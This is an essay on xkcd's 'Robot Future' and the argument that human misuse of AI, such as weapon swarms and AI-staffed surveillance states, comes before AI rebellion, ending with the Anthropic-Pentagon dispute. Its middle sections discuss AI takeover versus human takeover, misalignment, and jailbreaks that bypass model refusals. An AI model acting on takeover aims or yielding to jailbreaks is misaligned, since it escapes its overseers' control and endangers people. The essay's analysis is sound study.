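# The xkcd comic "Robot Future" and the argument that human misuse of AI comes before AI rebellion

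## What does the comic say, and what was Munroe responding to?

"Robot Future", number 1968 in the webcomic xkcd, is a one-panel comic about artificial intelligence (AI) published on 16 March 2018. It is about the order in which AI might become dangerous, first because people misuse it and only later, perhaps, because it turns against them. Randall Munroe, whom TIME's *Randall Munroe Draws His Own Conclusions* calls a "former NASA roboticist", has drawn xkcd since 2005. He also writes *What If?*, which gives carefully researched answers to absurd questions from readers.

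xkcd's *Robot Future* (2018) consists of a single timeline, an arrow running from left to right with three labelled ticks. The first is "Now", the second is "AI becomes advanced enough to control unstoppable swarms of killer robots", and the third is "AI becomes self-aware and rebels against human control". Three question marks are above the arrowhead. Below the line, Munroe labels a bracket between the second and third ticks "The part I'm worried about", and another from the third tick to the question marks "The part lots of people seem to worry about".

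In the comic's title text, which appears when a reader's pointer rests on the picture, Munroe writes that "we already live in a world of flying robots killing people". He adds that he worries about "who the machines give power to", not "how powerful the machines are".

The article *1968* on explain xkcd, a fan-written wiki, takes that last phrase to mean that the machines take over and then hand power to humans they choose. A plainer reading is that the machines choose nothing and, like any weapon, give power to whoever owns them. That reading is almost certainly right, because the machines have not yet rebelled in the bracketed period that worries Munroe.

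Without the title text, the comic would be much vaguer, because the panel shows no human master. The second label mentions only an AI that can control swarms. The third label implies that people still control the AI before it rebels, but only the title text presents those people as the danger. The title text also makes the timeline a little less clear. If flying robots already kill people, then some of the danger falls in the period that Munroe left without a bracket, and the swarms would increase a power that somebody holds today.

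Munroe gives no probabilities and puts no dates on the ticks, so the gap between the swarms and the rebellion could be five years or a century. He draws the rebellion on the same line as everything else, with no "if" attached, so he isn't claiming that it is impossible. He gives no reason why the swarms should come first, and other people have had to make that case. The word "worried" is also vague. Someone might worry more about the first bracket because it is nearer, because it is more likely, or because everyone else is looking at the second, and the panel fits any of these reasons.

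### Munroe's other robots

Munroe had joked about drones years earlier. His 2009 comic *More Accurate* (xkcd 652) spoofs the *Terminator* films, in which a machine intelligence sends a humanoid killer back in time to murder a woman named Sarah Connor. In the comic, a man with a shotgun bursts in on Sarah and promises to protect her from the robot assassin. Halfway through his speech, both of them vanish in an explosion, and the last panel shows a drone above the bomb site. In the title text, Munroe remarks that there are now "actual fleets of robot assassins patrolling the skies". explain xkcd's *652* points out that people controlled the real aircraft remotely. The joke is about how films picture killer machines and does not yet involve the people who own the drones.

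In *Robot Apocalypse*, a 2012 *What If?* piece, Munroe answers a reader who asked how long humanity would last against a robot uprising. He calls himself "by no means an expert", but says his first job out of college, working on robots at NASA, taught him that the robots would all break down or get stuck against walls. He then imagines every existing machine turning on us at once. Laboratory robots charge at the door and fall over, and phones vibrate themselves off kitchen tables in the hope of hitting a toe. Cars would do real damage, mostly to the people inside them. Munroe estimates that roughly ten million cars are on American roads at any moment, since Americans drive about three trillion miles a year at an average of some 30 miles an hour, or 100 billion hours in total. He thinks military drones come closest to the *Terminator* picture, but they would soon run out of fuel and missiles.

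The piece is less reassuring than its reputation as a joke suggests. Munroe assumes from the start that technology does not advance, so we can infer little about later robots from the clumsiness of those in 2012. He also treats nuclear weapons differently from the rest, because although people may have to turn the keys, computers carry the messages to those people, and computers can lie. He answers that nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses, which wreck electronics, so machines that wanted to replace us would endanger themselves by using the weapons.

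Munroe had already drawn obedient robots in "The Three Laws of Robotics", from late 2015. According to explain xkcd's *1613*, the laws come from the science-fiction author Isaac Asimov. In short, they tell a robot not to harm humans, to obey orders and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Munroe tabulates what happens if the order changes. In the transcription on the blog Rad Geek People's Daily, Asimov's own order yields a "balanced world", while putting obedience ahead of not harming humans yields a "killbot hellscape". A commenter on explain xkcd's *Talk:1613* noticed that the hellscape appears in exactly the three of six possible orderings where obedience outranks not harming humans, and concluded that evil humans are entirely to blame. "Entirely" is too strong, since robots that obey every order will also obey careless ones. Still, the comic already contains the worry of "Robot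 Future", that robots could cause disaster by doing what people tell them, without rebelling.

When machines do become sentient in Munroe's comics, they tend to be nice. xkcd's *Judgment Day*, which explain xkcd's *1539* dates to early 2016, is named after the day in the *Terminator* story when the machines start a nuclear war. In the comic, the computers that control the nuclear arsenal become sentient and launch the missiles into the sun. Readers in a forum thread, *xkcd Judgment Day*, complained about the orbital mechanics. A comic from June 2022, the subject of explain xkcd's *2635*, shows three superintelligent AIs floating above two people and droning on about the Turing test and the trolley problem, because the AI researchers who made them like to talk about those things.

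The xkcd comic most similar to "Robot Future" is "Robots", which came out a month earlier. Munroe was responding to a video that the robotics company Boston Dynamics posted in February 2018, in which a four-legged robot opens a door for another one. According to explain xkcd's *1955*, the video drew more than four million views in a day and many jokes that humanity was doomed. In the comic, one character announces that we're all going to die. Another answers that, given how humans treat anything they see as a threat, it's the robots who should be afraid. In the title text of xkcd's *Robots*, Munroe advises readers to be nervous about "the people with the resources to build them" instead of the robots. This is the best evidence for the plain reading of the title text of "Robot Future", because it makes the same point in words that can't refer to machines handing out power.

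Munroe doesn't discuss AI risk in two long interviews from the time of his book *What If? 2*. In TED's *Randall Munroe answers your wildest questions (Transcript)* (2022) and a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, he talks about geysers, punch cards and skyscrapers. In his comics, he consistently makes fun of the robot uprising and takes armed machines and their owners seriously, but he doesn't present a worked-out theory of AI.

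### Early 2018

Munroe doesn't name the "lots of people" in his second caption. He may have meant the commenters under the Boston Dynamics video, or the famous men whom Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* lists as making headlines about the dangers of AI: Bill Gates, the physicists Max Tegmark and Stephen Hawking, and Elon Musk, who called AI "the biggest existential threat".

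The second group does not fit the caption well, as two open letters from 2015 show. Both came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, reported the first on 11 January. In that letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories, including Hawking and Musk, praise the potential benefits of AI, mention "potential pitfalls" and ask for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention self-aware machines or a revolt. It is far milder than the fans at explain xkcd suggest when they place it at the far end of Munroe's timeline, as a warning about creating something uncontrollable.

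The second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (July 2015), defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. An armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria would count, but a cruise missile would not, nor would a remotely piloted drone for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The signatories thought such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Because the weapons need no rare materials, the signatories expected them to become cheap, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and to reach terrorists, dictators who want to control their populations, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

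That is the worry Munroe marks with his first bracket, stated nearly three years before the comic. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, lists Hawking, Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among the signatories. All three had also signed the January letter. So the best-known people who worried about losing control of AI were also publicly worried about what other people would do with it, and the comic draws a sharper contrast between "I" and "lots of people" than there was in reality.

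Russell and the Future of Life Institute later released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, on 12 November 2017. In it an executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive, and boasts that a $25 million order of these "unstoppable" machines could kill half a city. Unknown parties then use them to murder politicians and student activists. Russell said he wanted to replace the *Terminator* idea of autonomous weapons with something more realistic. The release was timed to come just before a United Nations meeting on such weapons. Cobb (2017) wrote that week in *The serious stuff*, a post on a biology blog, that representatives of more than 70 states were due to meet from 13 to 17 November.

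Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, called *Slaughterbots* "very much science fiction" in an op-ed that CNAS (2017) excerpted on 22 December. He argued that every weapon meets a countermeasure and that even chicken wire could stop the film's drones. Russell and three co-authors replied in January 2018 that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction, since an attacker can launch as many as he likes. When Munroe wrote "unstoppable swarms" two months later, he took for granted what the two sides were disputing. He may have had the film in mind. The fan wiki points out the shared theme, but the comic doesn't refer to the film directly.

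Fans have also drawn a weaker connection to Hawking, who died on 14 March 2018, two days before "Robot Future" appeared. Some readers had expected a tribute. The wiki's editors note that the comic's subject was close to Hawking's fears, but say this "could be a coincidence". The connection is a guess, and the editors' version places Hawking's fears only at the far end of the comic's timeline, although he also signed the weapons letter.

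### Misuse, misalignment and the two brackets

The dangers in Munroe's first and second brackets are roughly what people who write about AI risk call *misuse* and *misalignment*. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system that does what they ask. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its makers or operators did not intend, and *alignment* is the work of making systems pursue the intended ones. A dictator who sends a swarm of drones to kill dissidents is misusing it. If the swarm drops its orders and pursues a goal nobody meant to give it, it is misaligned. The obedient swarm is aligned with the dictator, so alignment with an operator does not protect anyone else.

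The fit is only rough, mainly because Munroe's third tick makes rebellion depend on self-awareness, whereas misalignment requires neither. A swarm that learned in training to attack anything shaped like a tank might attack a bus. It would be pursuing an aim its makers did not intend, without being self-aware or rebelling, and this would happen within the first bracket. The computers of "Judgment Day", by contrast, are self-aware and act against their builders' purposes, so they are misaligned by the strict definition, even though everyone benefits from what they do.

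The brackets also meet, as if misuse ended when rebellion began. But misuse need not end then, since some people could still give orders to obedient machines while other machines disobeyed.

"Killer robots" is also a looser term than "autonomous weapons". The 2015 definition covers a drone swarm if the AI picks the target, but not if an officer picks it and the AI merely keeps the drones in formation. Munroe's label covers both. The difference may not matter much for his purposes, because either kind of swarm gives power to the officer's side. The remotely piloted drones his title text refers to were the flying robots already killing people in 2018, and they are not autonomous weapons by that definition.

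## Why think that human misuse comes first, and who argues it?

"Robot Future" seems to have had almost no influence on the literature about AI risk. The only source that clearly uses it is the fan wiki explain xkcd. The argument that misuse comes first is older than the comic, and other people have made it independently of Munroe.

By July 2013 the argument had reached LessWrong, a forum whose members worry a great deal about AI escaping human control. *Near-Term Risk*, a post about killer robots as a threat to freedom and democracy, reported that a search of the forum for phrases such as "checks and balances" had found no group discussion of the problem. In 2016 a blogger at Econlib, replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on misaligned AI, thought dangerous AI plausible "only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". In June 2018, three months after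 the comic, Slashdot's *Killer Robots Will Only Exist If We Are Stupid Enough* relayed a Guardian report about the Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who considered the robot uprising a Hollywood fantasy and a distraction from more pressing problems.

The view is common enough that *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) has a heading for it, "The Danger is Not AI", and treats introductory reading as enough to refute it. But the heading covers two different views. People who think AI can never be dangerous by itself disagree with alignment researchers, while those who think people will do harm with it first may not. Munroe seems to hold only the second view, since he drew a rebellion on his timeline.

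People who make the argument tend to treat three claims as one: that misuse will come earlier than rebellion, that it is more likely, and that it deserves more attention now. These claims need different premises. A smoker will almost certainly catch a cold before he gets lung cancer, and is more likely to get the cold, but that doesn't make the cold a better reason to see a doctor.

### Earlier

Misuse can come before rebellion only if there is a period when AI can do serious harm on someone's orders but can't yet defeat the people giving them. Someone who wants to do harm must also have access to AI during that period. Few people would dispute that second condition, so the claim depends mostly on AI improving gradually.

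In *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, a book published the same year as the comic, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that change would be gradual. *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the book, in which he said he was "less worried about AI" because it is the culmination of machine learning, automation and autonomy, whose security risks are already with us. Most of the risks of robot soldiers, for example, already exist in autonomous weapons. He borrows a joke from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects somewhat less belligerent machines long before the truly belligerent ones, and before those the "really grumpy" and "quite annoying" ones. Schneier concludes that we will see new dangers coming, which is a little hopeful, since people may see a danger and still not act on it.

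Schneier's worry is slightly different from Munroe's. He is concerned that robots act directly on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every machine of the same type. Munroe's title text suggests that a swarm gives power to its owner, but anyone who found such a flaw would gain that power.

The undated essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The writer expects an "AGI-1", which is very capable but not quite superhuman, to come before AGI, and thinks some people will inevitably use it for harm. The writer cites image generators as evidence. DALL-E's makers stopped users from producing pornography or pictures of famous people, but when a similar system, Stable Diffusion, became available, those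 were among the first things people made with it.

That example shows how quickly people find bad uses for a tool, but not that those uses will be catastrophic. The writer gives a better reason in the comments. Misalignment mainly becomes a problem when an AI produces work that people can't fully check, whereas people can deliberately do harm with a much simpler system. They can already do harm with Stable Diffusion, for example. It could in principle also be hiding hypnotic messages in its pictures to make us breed more cats, but nobody seriously thinks it is, because it has no concept of such a plan.

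Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who attacks machine-learning systems to find their weaknesses, reaches the same order by similar reasoning. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025), which he wrote in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, ranks harms by how capable a model must be to cause them. He thought that large-scale phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over passwords or money, needed models little better than those of early 2025. Mass surveillance needed slightly better ones, and mass unemployment much better ones. He thought "Doom", his term for human extinction or the permanent loss of our autonomy, would need a highly intelligent model that can act without human review, since no reviewer would approve a plan to kill everyone.

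Carlini acknowledges that his argument would fail if AI went from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks, perhaps by rewriting its own code. People would then have no time to react to the earlier harms before the last one arrived. He thinks this is unlikely. The claim about the order of harms therefore depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress, and alignment researchers have further objections to the claim.

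### Likelier

Carlini also calls Doom "strictly less likely" than the nearer harms. This is almost a matter of logic, because if every future that contains Doom contains other very bad things first, Doom can't be more probable than they are. But his list of those things includes phishing and job losses, and it's unsurprising that extinction is less likely than widespread phishing.

Munroe's worry calls for a harder comparison, between a *human takeover* and an *AI takeover*. In a human takeover, a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize lasting control over everyone else. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Neither scenario includes the other, so we can't use Carlini's logic to rank them. For example, an AI takeover could happen even if no human dictator ever came close to succeeding.

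*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* tries to make the comparison with numbers. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, had estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AI if somebody develops AGI by 2070. The essay objects that this estimate implicitly assumes humanity will survive the deliberate use of AGI-1 for harm.

Suppose that misuse has a probability *m* of stopping humanity before it reaches AGI, and that AGI otherwise arrives. The overall chance of a misalignment catastrophe is then 0.15 × (1 − *m*). If *m* is 20%, that chance is 12%. Misuse is the greater danger whenever *m* is above about 13%. The writer puts the overall chance of a misalignment catastrophe "well below 5%". On this formula alone, *m* would have to be more than two-thirds, though the writer also expects work against misuse to make AI safer or slow down research.

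The complaint is weaker than it looks, because the Future Fund's figure applies only to worlds in which somebody develops AGI, which already excludes any world that misuse wrecks beforehand. A commenter on the essay also objects that misuse removes the later danger of an AI takeover only if it is bad enough to keep humanity from ever facing one. A swarm that killed half a city would not do that, and neither would a swarm that kept a dictator in power, since the dictator might well go on to build AGI. A human takeover could therefore be a catastrophe and still leave the risk of an AI takeover unchanged.

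So anyone who claims that misuse is more likely needs to explain how a few people could use obedient machines to take control and keep it, because the order of events doesn't establish that claim.

### How obedient machines could keep a ruler in power

A ruler needs soldiers to shoot, police to arrest people, and clerks to keep the records and pay the wages. Carlini uses the political scientists' term *winning coalition* for the people a ruler has to keep content to stay in power. In a democracy that is roughly a plurality of the population, and in an autocracy, he suggests, it is often something like 10% to 20%. In a country of 50 million people, even 10% is five million, any of whom might want something in return for their loyalty.

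People ordered to carry out surveillance can refuse, but Carlini's history of surveillance shows how technology has been reducing the number of people needed to do it. In 1900 a government that wanted to watch a dissident needed a large team to follow him. By the 1950s one person could listen in on many telephone lines, and by the 2000s one person at a desk could track almost anyone. Somebody still had to do the watching, though, and that person might decide the work was wrong, tell a newspaper or resign. A language model is cheaper, and Carlini thinks it "will never refuse to do the work". The officials who remain see only totals, such as the number of students deported, and never have to look at the people they are harming.

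If machines take over enough of these jobs, the ruler needs only what Carlini calls a "trivial slice" of the population, and can safely make everyone else unhappy. The swarms in Munroe's comic would replace the soldiers, but people would still have to collect taxes, maintain the drones and decide whom to attack, and those people could go on strike. The threat becomes much more serious when the ruler also has obedient software to do the office work.

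The arrangement could also last. Dictatorships often end when insiders defect, and a government staffed by machines would have few insiders who could defect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how a totalitarian regime could use AI to entrench itself, perhaps irreversibly, and how a society could fix its current moral mistakes in place. It gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained on the values of the 1960s. It also notes that AI depends on data centres, computing power and large stores of data, which are already unequally distributed.

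None of this makes a human takeover inevitable. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe, even when the technology does exactly what its operators intend. An account of how it leads to catastrophe must explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Carlini explains one such failure well, the loss of people inside the government who can say no. He says much less about courts, elections, rival companies or foreign states with their own AI, or about how a group that controls an AI would gain control of an army. He admits that the subject is outside his field and stops there.

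The premise of obedience also needs qualifying, because AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. Carlini gives two reasons not to rely on these refusals. Attackers can use *jailbreaks*, inputs that bypass a model's training, and models are easy to deceive. Without information about the user, a model can't distinguish someone who wants to fix a flaw in a program from someone who wants to exploit it. Both reasons apply to outsiders who misuse somebody else's model. A government that trained its own model would not need to trick it, so refusals offer even less protection against a human takeover than Carlini's examples suggest.

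The blogger at Econlib draws almost the opposite conclusion about removing people. Because human error and passion have so often played a part in nuclear politics, the blogger is "a little less worried" by a greater role for AI, and finds governments' AIs no scarier than the governments themselves. People who can refuse an order can also panic, and steadiness matters most in a decision like a nuclear launch, where a few people could kill millions by mistake. But repression needs the daily cooperation of thousands, and there people's ability to refuse probably does more good than harm.

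People who fear misuse also disagree about whose misuse to fear. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* describes powerful systems spreading rapidly from a research group to everyone else, including terrorists, jilted lovers and pranksters. *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 blog post by an AI safety researcher, argues that only a few parties may be able to afford the best systems, because more intelligence takes more computing power, data and energy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described AGI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and the researcher asks whether the company or the AI rules that country.

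The remedies conflict, because keeping strong AI away from terrorists means leaving it with a small number of governments and companies, which are in the best position to stage a takeover. *All Watched Over* would accept some risk to avoid this, because "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and it explicitly counts the AI itself as a party.

### More attention now

Even if misuse were earlier and likelier than rebellion, it would not necessarily deserve more attention. That depends on how bad each outcome would be, how much further work would help, and whether the work can wait. If making AI safe from rebellion takes twenty years, someone who expects a rebellion in twenty years should start now.

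*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that alignment is important but that "alignment-first" is the wrong order, because an AI that refused to do harm even when a cunning adversary ordered it to would almost certainly not do harm by accident either. A commenter replies that this gets the requirements backwards. Before an AI can reliably refuse a bad order, its makers must be able to control what it does at all, which is the alignment problem. That seems right, so the essay's proposal includes the alignment work it was meant to postpone.

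Two other commenters argue over which of two magic buttons they would rather press. One makes every government cooperate on AI safety but leaves the technical problem unsolved. The other provides a working alignment method without changing politics. The commenter who prefers the first button doubts that a company chasing profit would use the method. The other replies that a world with the second button would at least have the solution. After a long exchange, neither concedes.

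Carlini has a more practical reason to start with the nearer harms. People can imagine losing a job more easily than they can imagine an AI blacking out the sun, so the nearer harms are more likely to persuade them, and the resulting policies could later extend to Doom. He does not dismiss Doom "out of hand" and wants those who fear it to keep pushing for change. He also recognizes that his plan might fail if society gets used to each new harm while the technology advances.

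Schneier is harder to classify, because in 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but then explained that he didn't expect AI to cause extinction. He had focused on the comparison and paid too little attention to the word "extinction". He agreed with three other writers that more weight should go to the more urgent risks, including the use of AI by "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations".

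Podcast interviews give some idea of how people divide on these questions. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to April 2025, which feature long conversations with scientists, executives and other public figures. They had two language models independently summarise what each guest said about AI and break it into premises and conclusions, and a third model reconciled the results. The models sorted the resulting 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral.

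In their September 2026 revision, Truong and colleagues list eight speakers who held that the danger is human misuse, not AI acting for itself. They class this position as optimistic, which is odd because it includes the view that people will use AI to endanger civilisation. Munroe might well count as an optimist under the same scheme. On the pessimistic side, seven speakers feared that concentrated AI would allow authoritarian control, and three that it would help malevolent people cause a catastrophe. The count of eight therefore understates how many speakers feared misuse, since it covers only those who thought misuse was the danger instead of autonomous AI.

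The figures are rough. Fridman's guests are mostly men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk. The models also had to fill in unstated premises in about 96% of the arguments. Still, when the models compared optimists and pessimists about extinction in the study's first version, they traced barely 1% of the disagreements to a difference in moral values. The largest share, 37%, began with a disagreement about cause and effect. If that is right, people who want more attention for misuse mostly share their opponents' values but expect different things to happen.

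The revision also lists four speakers for the complaint that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns. These are two separate complaints, and someone who dislikes regulation could make the first without caring about neglected harms. The second is a claim about the audience, so it needs evidence about listeners rather than a podcast guest's opinion.

According to *AI could defeat all of us combined*, many people instinctively assume that any danger from AI will come from human misuse, and find the idea of AI going to war with us comical. Carlini describes a different audience. He knows "entirely reasonable" researchers who hear about Doom, decide that it sounds like science fiction, and because of this dismiss the nearer risks too.

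## How much of the comic's first stage exists today?

The first danger in "Robot Future" begins when AI can control "unstoppable swarms of killer robots". Limited kinds of killer robots have existed for decades, but armed swarms were still in development in early 2026. Enemies can also disrupt ordinary drones by jamming their radio links.

### Killer robots

explain xkcd notes that combat drones "are not yet autonomous". That fits remotely piloted aircraft, but other weapons were already choosing their own targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military AI, give the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy as examples. Both attack radar installations without a person approving the particular target. A newer American anti-ship missile can pick out one vessel from a group.

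People still decide when to launch these weapons, where to send them and what kind of target they may hit, so the machine has few choices left. The anti-ship missile is also hard to classify under the definition in the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. The signatories excluded cruise missiles, but a missile that selects which ship to hit seems to do what they wanted to ban.

Manufacturers in Ukraine have been adding a more modest ability called "last mile" autonomy. A pilot flies the drone, and software takes over if the radio link fails. One manufacturer, TAF Drones, says its module can hit a moving target after the link is lost. This is the company's own claim, so it is better evidence that such modules are on sale than that they work well in battle.

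Other companies are working on aircraft that could receive a broad goal and plan their own attack. Wood and colleagues list Boeing's Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma, which are mostly meant to accompany a human pilot as wingmen. The German firm Helsing has let its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter, with a person aboard to supervise, in mock combat against a piloted one. The test doesn't show how the software would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it.

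Swarms are less advanced. In February 2026, Wood and colleagues wrote that AI-enabled drone swarms "may not be far over the horizon". An armed swarm would have to keep working after losing some of its members, while somebody was trying to break it up. In 2018, a reader of the fan wiki argued that Intel's drone light shows already proved that swarms could work together, but those drones only had to keep their places in a display.

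The best-known military AI of recent years is Israel's Lavender, software that gives people a risk score based on data such as their phone calls, their social media connections and how often they move house, then ranks them for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other infrastructure as targets. Israel says a human operator must approve every strike. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

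Neither system is an autonomous weapon, because a person makes the final decision. But someone given a ranked list may approve the names without much thought, which is one of Wood and colleagues' concerns. Lavender is also evidence that the power Munroe had in mind doesn't require swarms. A government that uses machines to draw up target lists can threaten far more people than its analysts could study one by one, even if every drone still has a pilot.

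### Unstoppable?

Ukrainian firms want last-mile autonomy because Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. The software they sell needs no link at the end of the flight. As jamming improves, armies have more reason to let drones complete attacks without a pilot, which is what campaigners against autonomous weapons fear.

A drone that is immune to jamming can still be stopped. The chicken wire that Paul Scharre recommended against the drones in *Slaughterbots* would work just as well against autonomous drones as piloted ones. A swarm may also be vulnerable to jamming, which autonomy was supposed to prevent, because its drones have to communicate with one another. Among other problems, Wood and colleagues raise the question of what an armed drone does when it loses contact with the swarm or with the drone leading it. Large numbers of drones, the point of Stuart Russell's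 reply to Scharre, could still overwhelm a defence even if no single drone were hard to stop, so whether an attack is unstoppable depends heavily on how many drones the attacker can afford.

These weapons also have to hit the right target. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would make only about nine hours of film at 24 frames per second, or under four hours at 60, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison is a little unfair, since neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical and the missile's designers probably chose more varied pictures. The question is still fair, because a buyer can learn very little from the number of images alone about how often the missile will pick the wrong target.

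### Who gets the power?

If one officer directs many machines, power shifts to that officer from the people who used to fly them. Wood and colleagues expect the officer to struggle as well, because more machines demand more attention. Commanders in a fast battle may start to see the officer as slowing everyone down. The officer, still nominally in charge, might then be approving decisions he has no time to understand.

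The company that makes the AI may also keep some power. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a long dispute over this with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

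Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. If Claude improved, the first reason would weaken, but the second would probably grow stronger because a more capable model could watch more people.

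On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. He said he would otherwise designate the company a *supply chain risk*, which allows the government to exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are an odd combination, since he was calling the company a danger while implying that its product was indispensable.

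Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and told him they were "very close".

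### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on almost everything. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and had misapplied a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system.

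The evidence about access to Claude badly weakened the government's case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it to do. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

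On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case 2–1 for the government, under a broader 2018 law. That law, as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the decision relied heavily on those verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to grant, so a supplier could be a risk without wishing anyone harm.

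On that reading, Anthropic's ordinary work is enough. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude had refused government users more than once. The majority also pointed to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges replied that the Pentagon could not use AI "trapped in amber". The Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them.

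The majority was right that a maker keeps this kind of influence. But every company that trains its own models has it, so the argument singles out Anthropic only if the company's willingness to refuse is what makes it a risk. The evidence of trouble was also fairly thin. One of the refusals, in 2025, happened when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version for national security work. The California court also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation abroad.

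The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The disagreement is about motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the appeals majority thought the government had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. Even if Anthropic wins,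 the Pentagon might not return as a customer. Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work elsewhere.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is that voters choose a president to command the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on it. The argument also has a practical side. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon phone the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. An officer in the middle of a battle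 would understandably not want to do that.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he held that a supplier may still say what its product is unfit for, and he offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at people who act by deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

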